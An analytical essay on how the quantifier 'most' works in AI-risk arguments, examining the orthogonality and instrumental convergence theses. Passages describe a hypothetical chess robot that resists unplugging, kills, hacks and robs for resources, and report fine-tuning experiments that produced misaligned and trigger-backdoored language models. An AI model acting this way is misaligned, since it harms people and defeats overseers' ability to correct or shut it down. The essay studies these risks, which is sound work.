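# What "Most" Means in the Classic Arguments for AI Risk

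## Four meanings of "most" and how to test an argument against them

Arguments for AI risk give reasons to think that advanced AI systems could do severe and perhaps irreversible harm, up to ending human control over the future. Several of the best-known ones are very general. They go from a claim about most of the goals an artificial agent could have to a conclusion about the agents people will build. One argument is that a highly intelligent agent could pursue nearly any goal. Another is that most goals would give an agent a reason to gather power and resources. A third is that nearly any measurable stand-in for what people want goes wrong once a strong optimizer pursues it.

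These arguments depend on a quantifier, a word such as "most", "nearly any" or "all" that fixes how much of a set a claim covers. In ordinary speech "most" means more than half, which is clear for a finite set such as a bag of forty marbles. But if a goal can give an outcome any real number as its value, there are infinitely many goals, and "more than half" of them means nothing until someone has said how to compare the sizes of infinite sets. In *Measure and Category*, Oxtoby (1971) refers to most points of an interval "in the sense of cardinal number, or measure, or category", where category is the topological notion behind the word "generic". The same set can contain most points in one of these senses and very few in another. Physicists and philosophers of physics have added a fourth sense, typicality.

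### Counting and measuring

On the cardinality reading, "most" means that one set has more members than another. For finite sets, you can check this by counting. Most of the whole numbers from 1 to 10 are not prime, because four are prime (2, 3, 5 and 7) and six are not.

Nobody can finish counting an infinite set, so mathematicians compare infinite sets by pairing off their members. Two sets have the same cardinality if some pairing leaves no member of either set unmatched. Pairing 1 with 10, 2 with 20, 3 with 30 and so on shows that the multiples of ten have the same cardinality as all the whole numbers. The numbers that are not multiples of ten also have that cardinality, so neither set is larger by this measure, even though any ten consecutive numbers include only one multiple of ten.

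Cardinality sometimes shows that one infinite set is larger than another. Georg Cantor proved that no list contains every real number in an interval (the real numbers are all the points on the number line, fractions or not). Oxtoby shows how to list the numbers that solve some polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, such as √2, so in the sense of cardinality most real numbers solve no such equation. But infinite sets often have the same cardinality, even when they differ greatly in length. The Cantor set, for example, is what remains of the interval from 0 to 1 after removing its middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. After twenty rounds the remaining pieces have a total length of about 0.0003, and the Cantor set itself has length zero, yet it has the same cardinality as the whole interval.

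On the measure reading, "most" means the larger share of a space under a stated measure. A measure assigns each set a size, so that the combined size of sets that don't overlap is the sum of their sizes. Length, area, volume and probability are all measures. By length, most points on a metre rule lie beyond the 30-centimetre mark, because that part takes up 70 of the rule's 100 centimetres.

The drawback of this reading is that someone has to choose the measure, and the choice can change the answer. For example, among all squares with sides between 0 and 1, 60% have a side under 0.6 if the measure is uniform over side length, so most do. If the measure is uniform over area, only 36% do, because a side under 0.6 means an area under 0.36. Nothing about the squares favours side length over area. Cardinality doesn't settle the question either, because there are as many squares with sides under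 0.6 as there are with sides of 0.6 or more.

### Generic and typical

On the genericity reading, "most" means that the exceptions form a meager set, whatever their measure. A meager set is the union of a list of nowhere dense sets, and the list may be infinite. A set is nowhere dense if every interval, however short, contains a shorter interval that the set misses entirely. For example, a single point is nowhere dense, and an infinite list can include every fraction, so the fractions form a meager set and a generic real number is not a fraction.

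Measure gives the same answer in that case, because the fractions also have total length zero. The standard case where the answers differ is the Liouville numbers, named after the French mathematician Joseph Liouville. They are the non-fractions that fractions approximate extraordinarily well. For each Liouville number and every whole number n, however large, some fraction p/q with q above 1 lies within 1/qⁿ of the number. One example is 0.110001000…, which has a 1 in decimal places 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on, and zeros everywhere else.

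Oxtoby proves that the Liouville numbers are generic and that they have measure zero, using the same small intervals around fractions for both proofs. For each n, every Liouville number lies in one of these intervals. The intervals needed to cover the Liouville numbers between −1 and 1 have a total length of at most 5/(n − 2), which falls towards zero as n grows, so these numbers have measure zero. But every stretch of the line contains fractions, and so overlaps some of the intervals. The numbers outside the intervals are therefore nowhere dense for each n, which makes the set of numbers that are not Liouville numbers meager. "Most real numbers are Liouville numbers" is true on the genericity reading but false on the measure reading, since a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being a Liouville number. The documentation of *Volume of the set of Liouville numbers*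 in Mathlib, a library of computer-checked proofs, states more generally that two mutually exclusive properties can both be generic, each in its own sense.

Some genericity theorems prove the stronger result that the set with the feature is open and dense, meaning that it has points in every interval and each of its points has a small neighbourhood inside the set. Such a set can still have a small total length. For example, suppose we list the fractions and put an open interval of length 1/2048 around the first, one half as long around the second, and so on. Together these intervals form an open and dense set whose total length is at most 1/1024. A genericity theorem does establish that the exceptions are fragile, since there are points with the feature arbitrarily close to each of them.

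Typicality is the strictest of the four meanings. A feature is typical of a set if nearly all members have it, under a measure justified on independent grounds, so that one should expect a single member to have it. *Typicality in the foundations of statistical physics and Born's rule* (2019) gives the example that in most long sequences of coin tosses, about half the tosses are heads. Of all possible sequences of 1,000 tosses, fewer than one in a billion have fewer than 400 or more than 600 heads.

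The idea comes from statistical mechanics, which explains how gases and other bodies behave from the motions of their particles. In *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics*, Goldstein sets out Ludwig Boltzmann's explanation of why gas that starts at the bottom of a box soon fills it evenly. For 10²⁰ particles, the states in which the gas is visibly uneven take up roughly 1/N of the volume of all states with the same energy, where N is a number with 10²⁰ zeros. The gas would stay uneven only if its particles moved in an absurdly special way.

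A bare measure claim can be true with only a slim majority. Goldstein requires the set of exceptions to be tiny, and for him it makes no difference whether a set of exceptions has measure 1/2 or 3/4. He also restricts the measure. It has to be natural, meaning that people could have agreed on it before they considered the phenomenon in question. In mechanics it should also be stationary, which means that a set of states keeps its size as the system moves.

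Stationarity can rule out the uniform measure. Werndl (2013), in *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems*, uses a rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). The standard stationary measure for this rule gives extra weight to numbers near 0 and 1. Numbers below 0.01 make up 1% of the length but about 6.4% of the measure. Werndl notes that physicists sometimes just postulate their measure, and she thinks the one earlier attempt to justify a measure fails. Her own proposal, which she calls tentative, adds a premise about the probability distribution of the initial states. So even in physics, where the laws of motion are known, her defence of the measure depends partly on how systems come to be in their initial states.

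Even if nearly all possibilities share a feature, we should expect it in a particular case only under certain conditions. Wilhelm (2019) argues in *Typical* that typicality is not probability, and he has also written that people ought to expect what is typical. In *The Typical Principle*, he restricts that rule in two ways. First, the possibilities must be physically possible, and the measure over them must be one that the physical laws invoke. A contrived measure can make anything typical. For example, if all the weight is on one imaginary world where electrons have positive charge, positive electrons become typical. Second, the feature must be typical given everything the person knows. If a scientist knows that a colleague has prepared a gas in one of the rare states from which it will not spread, she should not expect it to spread, however few such states there are.

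Some physicists object that "typicality" is just a synonym for "probability". *Foundations of statistical mechanics and the status of the Born rule* (2019) makes this objection and adds that defenders of typicality never say how small a set of exceptions must be. Settling the dispute would do little to support an argument about AI, because the measure needs to be justified whether or not typicality is just probability.

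Frigg (2009), in *Typicality and the approach to equilibrium in Boltzmannian statistical mechanics*, raises a more damaging objection. He distinguishes three versions of the typicality explanation and finds that two of them fail because they leave out the dynamics, the laws that carry a system from one state to the next. Frigg and Werndl (2012), in *Demystifying typicality*, try to connect typicality to the dynamics. They argue that gases whose dynamics are epsilon-ergodic, a suitable mixing-like property, are typical, but they mean "typical" in a topological sense. This is the genericity reading, even though they call it typicality, so readers can't tell from the word "typical" alone which reading an author has in mind.

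### From "some" to "all"

The strength of a "most" claim is separate from its reading. The scale runs from some, through majority (over half), near-all (all but a small share) and almost all (all but measure zero), to all. Near-all and almost all sound alike, but Werndl defines a separate notion of typicality for each, and they respond differently to a change of measure. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) says that every measure which gives zero wherever the standard one does will agree with it about what is typical. That is guaranteed only when the exceptions have measure zero. Small sets above zero can grow, as the 1% that became 6.4% shows. The difference between near-all and almost all does little harm in physics, because the exceptions there are so small, but it can matter a good deal elsewhere. Almost all is also weaker than all, since any real number drawn at random had probability zero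 of being drawn.

As Goldstein explains, two of Boltzmann's critics refuted "all" when he had claimed only "by far most". Josef Loschmidt pointed out that if the velocity of every particle in a gas that has spread is reversed, the gas gathers again, so some states must behave in the "wrong" way. Ernst Zermelo reached a similar conclusion from a theorem that systems eventually return close to where they began. Boltzmann compared Zermelo to a dice player who calculates that a thousand ones in a row is possible, and concludes that his dice are loaded because he has never seen it. Someone who describes a few alarming goals and then generalizes about goals can make the opposite mistake, going from "some" to "most".

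How strong an argument must be depends on its conclusion. In the table, "selection process" means whatever actually determines an AI system's goals, such as its design, training data and training algorithm.

| Conclusion | Strength | Over what |
|---|---|---|
| A bad outcome is possible | Some | All the goals an agent could have |
| It cannot be ruled out | Some | The goals the selection process might still produce, as far as anyone knows |
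| It is likely | Majority | A probability that follows the selection process |
| It is nearly certain | Near-all | The same probability |

An argument that harm is "possible" doesn't require knowledge of how an AI system's goals are selected. Neither does an argument that "all" goals lead to harm, because if that were true, it would not matter how a system got its goal. Showing that harm "cannot be ruled out" takes slightly more than showing that it is possible, and a topological result can help. If dangerous goals lie arbitrarily close to every safe one, a process that only guarantees a goal near its target does not exclude them. This may be enough for an author who wants to shift the burden of proof to developers. An argument that harm is "likely", however, does require knowledge of the selection process.

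Eight lower-case letters make about 209 billion possible passwords, and hardly any of them are words. That doesn't mean the next person to choose one will choose gibberish. Suppose the dictionary has 30,000 eight-letter words and half of all people pick one of them. Then half of the choices fall on about one in seven million of the possible passwords. If a machine picks each letter at random instead, the chance of getting a word is about one in seven million, which matches the share of possible passwords that are words. The possible passwords are the same in both cases, so counting them can't show which process is at work.

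In an extreme example from physics, Goldstein cites Roger Penrose's estimate that the states in which the universe could have begun fill only one part in a number with 10¹²³ zeros of the available volume. By volume alone, such a beginning is extremely atypical. Goldstein responds that physics needs a further hypothesis about the initial state, not that we should doubt the universe began this way.

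### Equal shares of what?

An author who does not know the selection process can still try to assign a probability using the principle of indifference, which gives several possibilities the same probability if nothing known favours one over the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) credits the name to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who disliked the principle. It can work well in simple cases. If a prize is behind one of three doors and there is no clue which, a probability of 1/3 for each door seems hard to dispute.

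Unlike the doors, squares don't come already divided into possibilities. Someone who is indifferent between equal ranges of side length should bet that an unknown square has a side under 0.6, and someone who is indifferent between equal ranges of area should bet against it. The encyclopedia's example is a factory that produces cubes with sides of up to one foot. The chance that the next cube has a side under half a foot is 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8, depending on whether one treats equal ranges of length, face area or volume as equally likely. According to the encyclopedia, lengths and volumes also obey the axioms of probability, but nobody takes them for probabilities because of that.

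Particle physics shows that the right partition can depend on physical facts, which the principle of indifference can't supply. If two particles are placed in two boxes, the chance that each box gets one depends on how we count the arrangements. Under Maxwell–Boltzmann statistics, it matters which particle is where, so two of the four arrangements qualify and the chance is 1/2. Under Bose–Einstein statistics, only the number in each box matters, so one of three arrangements qualifies and the chance is 1/3. Fermi–Dirac statistics also forbid two particles from sharing a box, which leaves one arrangement and a chance of 1. Photons follow Bose–Einstein statistics and electrons follow Fermi–Dirac, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no known particles follow Maxwell–Boltzmann.

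The physicist E. T. Jaynes defended the principle by proposing that problems which differ only in how they are described should get the same probabilities. In problems with enough symmetry, only one assignment meets this requirement. Other defenders say that anyone who assigned unequal probabilities would be claiming knowledge that nobody has. Critics answer that someone who is completely ignorant should assign a range of probabilities, or none.

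A defender can also make the stronger claim that nearly all cases fit, not just a majority. If a change of measure multiplies the weight of any region by at most K, then exceptions with a 1% share before the change have at most a K% share after it. K is 2 when we switch from measuring squares by side to measuring them by area. This switch overturns the majority of squares with sides under 0.6, but it lowers the share with sides under 0.99 only from 99% to 98%. A claim about nearly all cases can therefore survive a good deal of disagreement about the right partition, though how much depends on the space. For cubes in a hundred dimensions, the share with sides under 0.99 drops from 99% by side to about 37% by volume, and the spaces of goals and network settings in AI arguments can have far more than a hundred dimensions. In the password example, K is about 3.5 million. Developers choose training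 methods to shift weight towards the systems they want, so an argument that relies on a tiny set of exceptions must also show that training does not shift enough weight to matter.

### The test

Four questions apply these distinctions to any argument about most goals, most reward functions or most proxies.

1. Which words carry the quantifier? Besides "most" they may be "typically", "almost any", "a wide range of" or "a random goal", and one argument may use a stronger word in its conclusion than in its premise.
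2. What does the conclusion need? The answer is a row of the table.
3. What does the support give? It may be a single example, a finite count, a volume, a genericity theorem, or a probability with evidence about the selection process behind it.
4. Does another reading reverse the verdict?

One simple argument is that most possible goals conflict with human welfare, so an advanced AI system will probably have such a goal. The word "probably" is justified only if these goals make up a majority when each goal is weighted by how likely training is to produce it. A few vivid examples show that some goals conflict with human welfare, which supports "possibly" but not "probably". Counting goals requires a finite list, since two infinite sets of goals may be the same size. It also requires a reason to think that training picks from the list roughly evenly. An argument without this support could still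 have a true conclusion, because evidence about how training works could show that the probability is high.

The same test applies to critics. Showing that a count yields no probability removes one reason for worry, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. A critic who replies that most AI systems so far have behaved acceptably is also using "most", in this case about a sample of past systems, and needs a reason to expect the next system to resemble them.

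The answer to the last question is often yes. A theorem about reward functions may count the ways of shuffling a fixed set of values among outcomes, but a majority of those shuffles can have less than half the total probability if some shuffles are more likely than others. For neural networks, most functions that fit the training data can share a property even though most of the volume of weight settings that fit the data produces functions without it.

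## The orthogonality thesis: intelligence with "more or less any final goal"

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the view that almost every level of intelligence "could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal". This contradicts the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent machine would also be wise, and so would treat people well. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. One of his examples is a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

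The words "in principle" limit the claim a good deal. Bostrom explains in a footnote that he means logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal might still be hard in practice. The claim covers all levels of intelligence, but only the high levels are in dispute, since anyone who can build a capable agent can make it less capable.

### Three claims under one name

Readers have taken the thesis to be any of three claims. The first, a modal claim, is that for nearly every goal, it is possible for a highly intelligent agent to have it. The second concerns the size of the set of exceptions that "nearly" allows. The third, a probabilistic claim, is that learning how intelligent an agent is gives you no information about its goals, so P(G | I) = P(G) for every set of goals G and every level of intelligence I.

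Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes on a graph, where each point is a possible agent. The graph shows which combinations can exist, but not how common they are. It's easy to read more into it, partly because many people use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports an informal poll in which 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. Both samples are tiny, and some respondents may have understood "no relationship" as "no logical implication".

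The modal claim can be true when the probabilistic one is false. Suppose there are 100 highly intelligent AI systems, of which 99 are benign, and 100 less intelligent ones, of which 50 are benign. Every combination exists, but learning that a system is highly intelligent raises the probability that it is benign from 74.5% to 99%.

Even the probabilistic claim, that intelligence carries no information about goals, would not make bad goals likely. If 99 out of 100 systems were benign at both levels of intelligence, the claim would hold and nearly every system would still be benign. To conclude that an AI system will almost certainly be hostile, one must also assume that its goals are like a random draw from a space of goals where only a tiny fraction are compatible with human survival. That assumption isn't part of the orthogonality thesis.

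### How large is the set of exceptions?

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a version of the thesis, but he first concedes that the original, "taken literally, is false". He and Bostrom describe several kinds of exception:

- **Goals that are too complex.** A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal. In Armstrong's extreme cases, writing the goal down takes five planets' worth of material, or the agent needs twenty years each time it checks what its goal is.
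- **Goals that undermine intelligence.** An agent with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The same goes for one that wants to impress people who would like it to be less efficient.
- **Goals tied to another level of intelligence.** An agent might want to prove the Gödel statement of the being it would become if it were more intelligent. A Gödel statement is, roughly, a truth that a particular formal reasoner cannot prove, so this target moves whenever the agent improves.

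The thesis also covers impossible goals because, as Armstrong points out, an intelligent agent can try to refute a basic rule of logic even though it will fail. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, take "more or less" to cover paradoxes like these rather than to set an ethical limit. Their reading fits Bostrom's text.

Neither Bostrom nor Armstrong estimates how many goals these exceptions include, and the number depends on the reading. A memory of N bits has 2ᴺ possible states, so it can hold at most 2ᴺ different goals. There are infinitely many finite descriptions of goals, so on the cardinality reading, most of them are impossible for any mind of fixed size.

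On the measure reading, whether the thesis holds depends on the measure chosen. If every description of up to 1,000 bits has equal weight, a mind with room for 900 bits can hold only about one in 2¹⁰⁰ of them. If instead all one-bit descriptions together have weight 1/2, all two-bit descriptions together have weight 1/4, and so on, the descriptions too long for that mind have a total weight of 1/2⁹⁰⁰.

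The genericity reading also has a problem with finite minds, which cannot hold a generic goal exactly. If a goal can give an intermediate outcome any real value between the worst and the best, only countably many of those values have finite descriptions. Like the fractions, they form a meager set of measure zero. If there are finitely many outcomes, a finite mind can still approximate any goal as closely as anyone likes. A defender could therefore take "more or less any goal" to mean "a goal close to any you choose", a claim that doesn't depend on how many exceptions there are.

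Armstrong also excludes goals that "refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence". Read literally, this removes almost all goals, if a goal can be any assignment of values to outcomes. Consider two outcomes that differ only in how intelligent the agent ends up. A goal that doesn't refer to intelligence must give them exactly the same value. If we plot the two values as a point in a square, such goals all lie on the diagonal, which has zero area and is nowhere dense.

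Armstrong presumably means only goals that give the agent a strong reason to become less capable, since a slight preference for staying clever poses no problem for the thesis. The size of that smaller class depends on how strong the reason must be and on the measure over goals. A claim about typical goals would require an independently justified measure, and neither author offers one.

The main use of the thesis doesn't require the exceptions to be few. Bostrom concludes that we can't simply assume a superintelligence will share values such as benevolence or humility. A single possible agent that is both highly intelligent and harmful is enough to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee benevolence, so the argument would still work if "more or less any final goal" were weakened to "some harmful final goals". But the thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't rebut the claim that intelligent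 agents are usually benevolent, which is about frequency.

### Armstrong's defence

Armstrong begins with agents that could exist in theory. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an agent that maximizes a reward signal. Any measurable goal can supply that signal, and AIXI's method is the same whichever goal does. AIXI cannot run on a real computer, so Armstrong imagines an agent like it, with some goal G, designing the best machine it can to pursue G in our world. That machine would be a physically possible, capable agent with goal G.

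Someone who denies this for some goal must hold that a wealthy, motivated society with a million years to work on the problem would fail to build an effective machine with that goal. They must also hold that no evolutionary pressure or pattern of reinforcement could produce one. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinary, and it is hard to disagree.

His argument benefits from a loose definition of a goal. An agent has a goal, under this definition, if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. A machine that reliably brings about G therefore has the goal G, whatever goes on inside it. A critic who thinks that having a goal involves understanding or endorsing it may not accept this.

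Armstrong then turns to human-level AI that people could build. If its design includes an explicit utility function, which scores outcomes, programmers could replace it with another. For other designs, he points to the range of human motives, from those of saints to those of serial killers. People also pursue a much wider range of instrumental goals than final ones, especially under threat. Someone with a gun to their head may put great effort into almost any task without becoming less intelligent. Armstrong suggests building the threatened agent and the gunman into a single program, so that whatever the gunman demands becomes the program's goal.

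Armstrong considers two rival views about superhuman AI. "Convergence" is the view that all human-designed superintelligent AI systems would end up with one of a small set of goals. "Incompleteness" is the view that there are large categories of goals that none of these systems could have. He objects to convergence because designers who saw it coming would try to prevent it, and the view requires every such attempt to fail.

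Armstrong adds an argument from oracles, AI systems that accurately answer questions about the world. If people could build an oracle, a human-level AI with goal G could ask it which action would best serve G, and together they would amount to a superintelligent agent with that goal. He accepts that his case against incompleteness is weaker. He also proposes having a committee of human-level AI systems check the superintelligence's actions, but admits this would fail if the superintelligence could trick any such committee.

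*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that these arguments refute only the claim that intelligent systems are guaranteed to converge on similar goals. Superintelligent systems could be capable of having any of a huge range of goals and still mostly have similar ones in practice, as humans do. The objection is right about what the arguments establish. At one point Armstrong restates the thesis as saying that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals. This could mean that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, or that intelligence hardly affects which goals are likely. His arguments support only the first reading.

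He is more careful about applying the thesis. He writes that the first advanced AI systems will come from particular teams, whose methods will probably focus on a narrow range of possible goals. For those teams, the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone won't produce good goals.

### Would an intelligent agent revise its goal?

Müller and Cannon accept that the thesis holds for one kind of intelligence, but deny that it supports the usual argument that AI could cause human extinction. In their reconstruction, that argument has two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The second premise drops both of Bostrom's hedges, so it covers all combinations rather than nearly all, although the argument needs only some harmful goal to be possible.

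They think the two premises use different notions of intelligence. The first is about general intelligence, the full human range of abilities and more, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. If so, the argument is invalid.

Müller and Cannon also argue that using one notion of intelligence throughout doesn't help. A general intelligence should be able to reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do. A purely instrumental one might not be a threat, because a chess program that knows nothing beyond the board cannot take over the world. To become dangerous, it would have to consider things like its power supply and its opponents' psychology. They ask why a system that can consider all this would not also consider whether winning is worth it. They find it arbitrary to suppose that a superhuman Go program could realise that being switched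 off would stop it from winning, but could not realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking it.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider any thought a human can, but would not necessarily accept it. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because intelligence includes avoiding false beliefs. If "better" means "better for winning at Go", the claim about promises is false, and a highly intelligent program would reject it. If "better" refers to an outside standard such as the Ten Commandments, the program could agree that keeping promises meets the standard but not care.

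An agent also has to judge a change of goal by the goal it already has, because before the change it has no other criterion. A paperclip maximizer deciding whether to preserve ecosystems instead will choose whichever option leads to more paperclips. Usually that means keeping its goal, but Häggström describes an exception. In his example, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it comes across unless the maximizer switches to preserving ecosystems, and offers 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximizer then switches because doing so leads to more paperclips.

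According to Häggström, this reply could fail if an objective morality existed, if any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and if discovering it compelled the agent to act on it. He doubts that all three are true, and admits that his own reply is partly circular because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

Bostrom had already suggested how the thesis could hold even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully grasps them. A system could be excellent at prediction and planning but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp those facts. Müller and Cannon could respond that such a system is not generally intelligent. The question is then whether an agent without that faculty can be capable enough to escape human control, and neither side has settled it.

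Müller and Cannon's evidence is that people sometimes revise their goals on ethical grounds. This shows that a general intelligence could revise its goals, but not that it would do so often or arrive at goals compatible with human survival. They accept that a superintelligence might judge human extinction to be ethically best. They also warn that highly capable instrumental AI could do significant damage, and they think existential risk from AI is worth investigating.

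Häggström also reaches a modest conclusion, that the argument leaves a nonzero risk as long as the three-part moral hypothesis isn't certain. He puts the risk over the next hundred years at about 10%, but bases that figure on a separate book, not on the orthogonality thesis.

He also describes a middle position, which he credits to Armstrong. As an agent revises its goal, the goal moves through the space of possible goals until it reaches a resting place. Under the orthogonality thesis most points are possible resting places, while under the moral hypothesis only one is. The middle position is that the number might be somewhere in between. Counting resting places could then be misleading. If nine out of ten were harmless, but 95% of starting goals, under some measure, led to the tenth, most starting goals would still end in harm. Häggström therefore says that designers should make sure an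 AI system's initial goal leads to a good resting place.

### From "any goal" to "probably a bad goal"

People also use the orthogonality thesis to argue that an advanced AI system will probably have bad goals. That argument requires a probability distribution over goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* quotes a comment by Robert Miles, who made a popular video about the thesis. He asks why we should expect to hit the target if we have no specific reason to think that we will sample from a tiny part of an enormous space. This is the same principle of indifference as in the cube factory example, applied to the space of goals.

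We have a specific reason to expect an uneven distribution of goals, because developers try to give AIs particular goals and hardly any developers want to wipe out humanity. They may still fail, and how often they do depends on how well their methods work. The thesis would be true whether those methods nearly always worked or nearly always failed.

In the essay's comments, one defender replies that orthogonality, combined with the idea that most goals lead to seizing resources, implies that "a random AI is probably not aligned". That may be true of a random AI, but nobody has shown that real AI systems resemble random ones. Another commenter accuses Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of work on AI risk, of inferring that alignment is hard from the mere possibility of harmful goals. A reply points out that Yudkowsky gives "further reasons" why the problem might be difficult right after that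 passage, so he, at least, was not relying on the thesis alone.

Bostrom comes closer to describing a probability distribution over goals when he writes that a superintelligence that values only the digits of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. If true, this is evidence about how an AI system's goals would be selected. But it's a separate claim from the orthogonality thesis, and developers don't simply build whatever is easiest. Bostrom also notes that we could predict an AI system's goals if its designers were competent enough to set them, or if it were a copy of a human brain and inherited the original's motives. In both cases, the goals AI systems actually had could fall within a narrow range even if the orthogonality thesis were true.

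In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin grants the orthogonality thesis and asks whether anything frightening follows when we add an account of what helps an agent reach its goals. People usually add the instrumental convergence thesis, that a wide range of final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same means, such as resources. Sharadin argues that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none would help with nearly any goal, but agents will rarely face that choice. The more worrying case is acquiring extreme rather than moderate resources, and he thinks it is false that this would help with a wide range of goals. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

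Sharadin considers the reply that some goals are open-ended, like calculating the digits of pi, so more resources always help. He mainly answers that Bostrom would then have to show what proportion of superintelligent agents will have open-ended goals. The orthogonality thesis doesn't establish that proportion, since it is equally compatible with an agent that wants gum and one that wants digits of pi. He adds that even for an open-ended goal, having vast resources is different from pursuing them, because the pursuit is difficult and can fail badly.

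Bostrom gives a partial reply in a footnote. Even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips might keep using resources to check its count, if it lost nothing by checking. This widens the range of goals that could be dangerous, but it depends on how the agent treats tiny gains in confidence, and it doesn't show how common such agents will be. Similarly, the gum example shows that some goals don't require extreme resources, but not that developers will mostly build agents with those goals. Developers might well prefer agents with ambitious, open-ended goals, and a defender could argue for that directly.

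### Language models trained to behave badly

The modal claim no longer rests on thought experiments alone. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 new examples. In each example, a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

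On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. These included malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. A later version of the work, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), reports rates of up to 50% in some models.

Comparison models that the team fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned. Neither did models trained on examples of insecure code in which the user explained that it was for a computer security class, so insecure code by itself was not enough to cause misalignment. The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. This model often gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present, but almost never otherwise.

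All the GPT-4o versions were made by briefly fine-tuning the same model, so they were probably similar in capability, though fine-tuning can weaken some of a model's abilities. This is good evidence that similarly capable models can have very different dispositions. It does not establish the full orthogonality thesis, because GPT-4o is not superintelligent and a tendency to give hostile answers may not be a final goal.

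The 20% figure is the share of one fine-tuned model's answers to eight questions that were misaligned, not the share of possible AI systems, or of systems developers are likely to release, that are misaligned. The researchers chose the questions and the flawed training data, and the rate was lower on a broader set of questions. Adding an innocent purpose to the users' requests brought the rate close to zero. Finding out how often ordinary training produces such a model would require a sample of ordinary training runs.

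## Instrumental convergence: means that serve "a wide range of final goals"

The orthogonality thesis leaves open what an agent with an unfamiliar goal would do. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, we can predict part of its behaviour because some means are useful for many different ends. Someone who wants to cure a disease and someone who wants to sail round the world both have a reason to earn money. Similarly, an AI system might gather resources or resist shutdown whether it wanted to make paperclips or prove theorems.

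### The chess robot

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's main example, developed in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot whose utility function rewards only winning as many games of chess as possible against good players.

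A chess robot can't win games once it is unplugged, so if it maximizes expected utility, it will try to stay plugged in. If it expects a particular roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it will try to kill him, since nothing in its utility function counts against murder. Omohundro also expects it to break into computers for processing power that would improve its play, and to rob banks for money to spend on chess books and tutors.

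The example assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility, which Omohundro also argues for. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, he describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. This person will travel in circles, wasting time and energy. According to a theorem in economics, an agent is safe from such losses only if it behaves as if it maximizes expected utility. Competitors and natural selection remove only the irrationalities that others are currently exploiting, but an AI system that can redesign itself could look for all of its own. Omohundro concludes that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system will converge on the same rational architecture.

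Bostrom doubts that the pressure toward coherent beliefs is so general. A bookmaker can drain money from someone with incoherent beliefs only if the two meet and the person agrees to bet. An agent that expects no such encounters may lose little by keeping its incoherent beliefs, and it saves the effort of fixing them.

The phrase "unless explicitly counteracted" limits Omohundro's conclusion, because developers will try to counteract these tendencies. He thinks barriers around a system won't work, since an intelligent system will treat a barrier as one more problem to solve. He proposes putting cooperative goals into the utility function and backing them up with laws and enforcement. The chess robot example shows what could happen if designers left such goals out, but not that they will leave them out.

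Bostrom keeps the idea but avoids the word "drive". He points out that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, although most people have good instrumental reasons to do it. He lists five kinds of means and gives a reason for each, along with cases where the reason is weaker.

| Means | Why it would help | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can keep working on its goal | The goal doesn't extend into the future, or a copy can carry on |
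| Keeping the same final goal | A future self with the same goal will pursue it | A change of goal would win a partner's trust or save storage |
| Better reasoning and knowledge | Better decisions are more likely to succeed | Thinking costs more than it gains, or good advice is available |
| Better technology | The same inputs produce more of what the agent wants | Development costs too much, or the goal rules the technology out |
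| More resources | Computing and construction use matter and energy | Resources are expensive to obtain, or rivals already hold them |

### Two ranges and an inference

Bostrom's formal statement is that these means would increase an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers from this that "many intelligent agents" are likely to pursue them.

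A means can help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations without helping with most goals in any particular situation. For example, with 100 goals and 100 situations, acquiring resources could help with each goal in 30 of the situations, spread so that in each situation it helps with 30 of the goals. It would then help with every goal in a wide range of situations, but in any given situation it would not help with 70 of the 100 goals.

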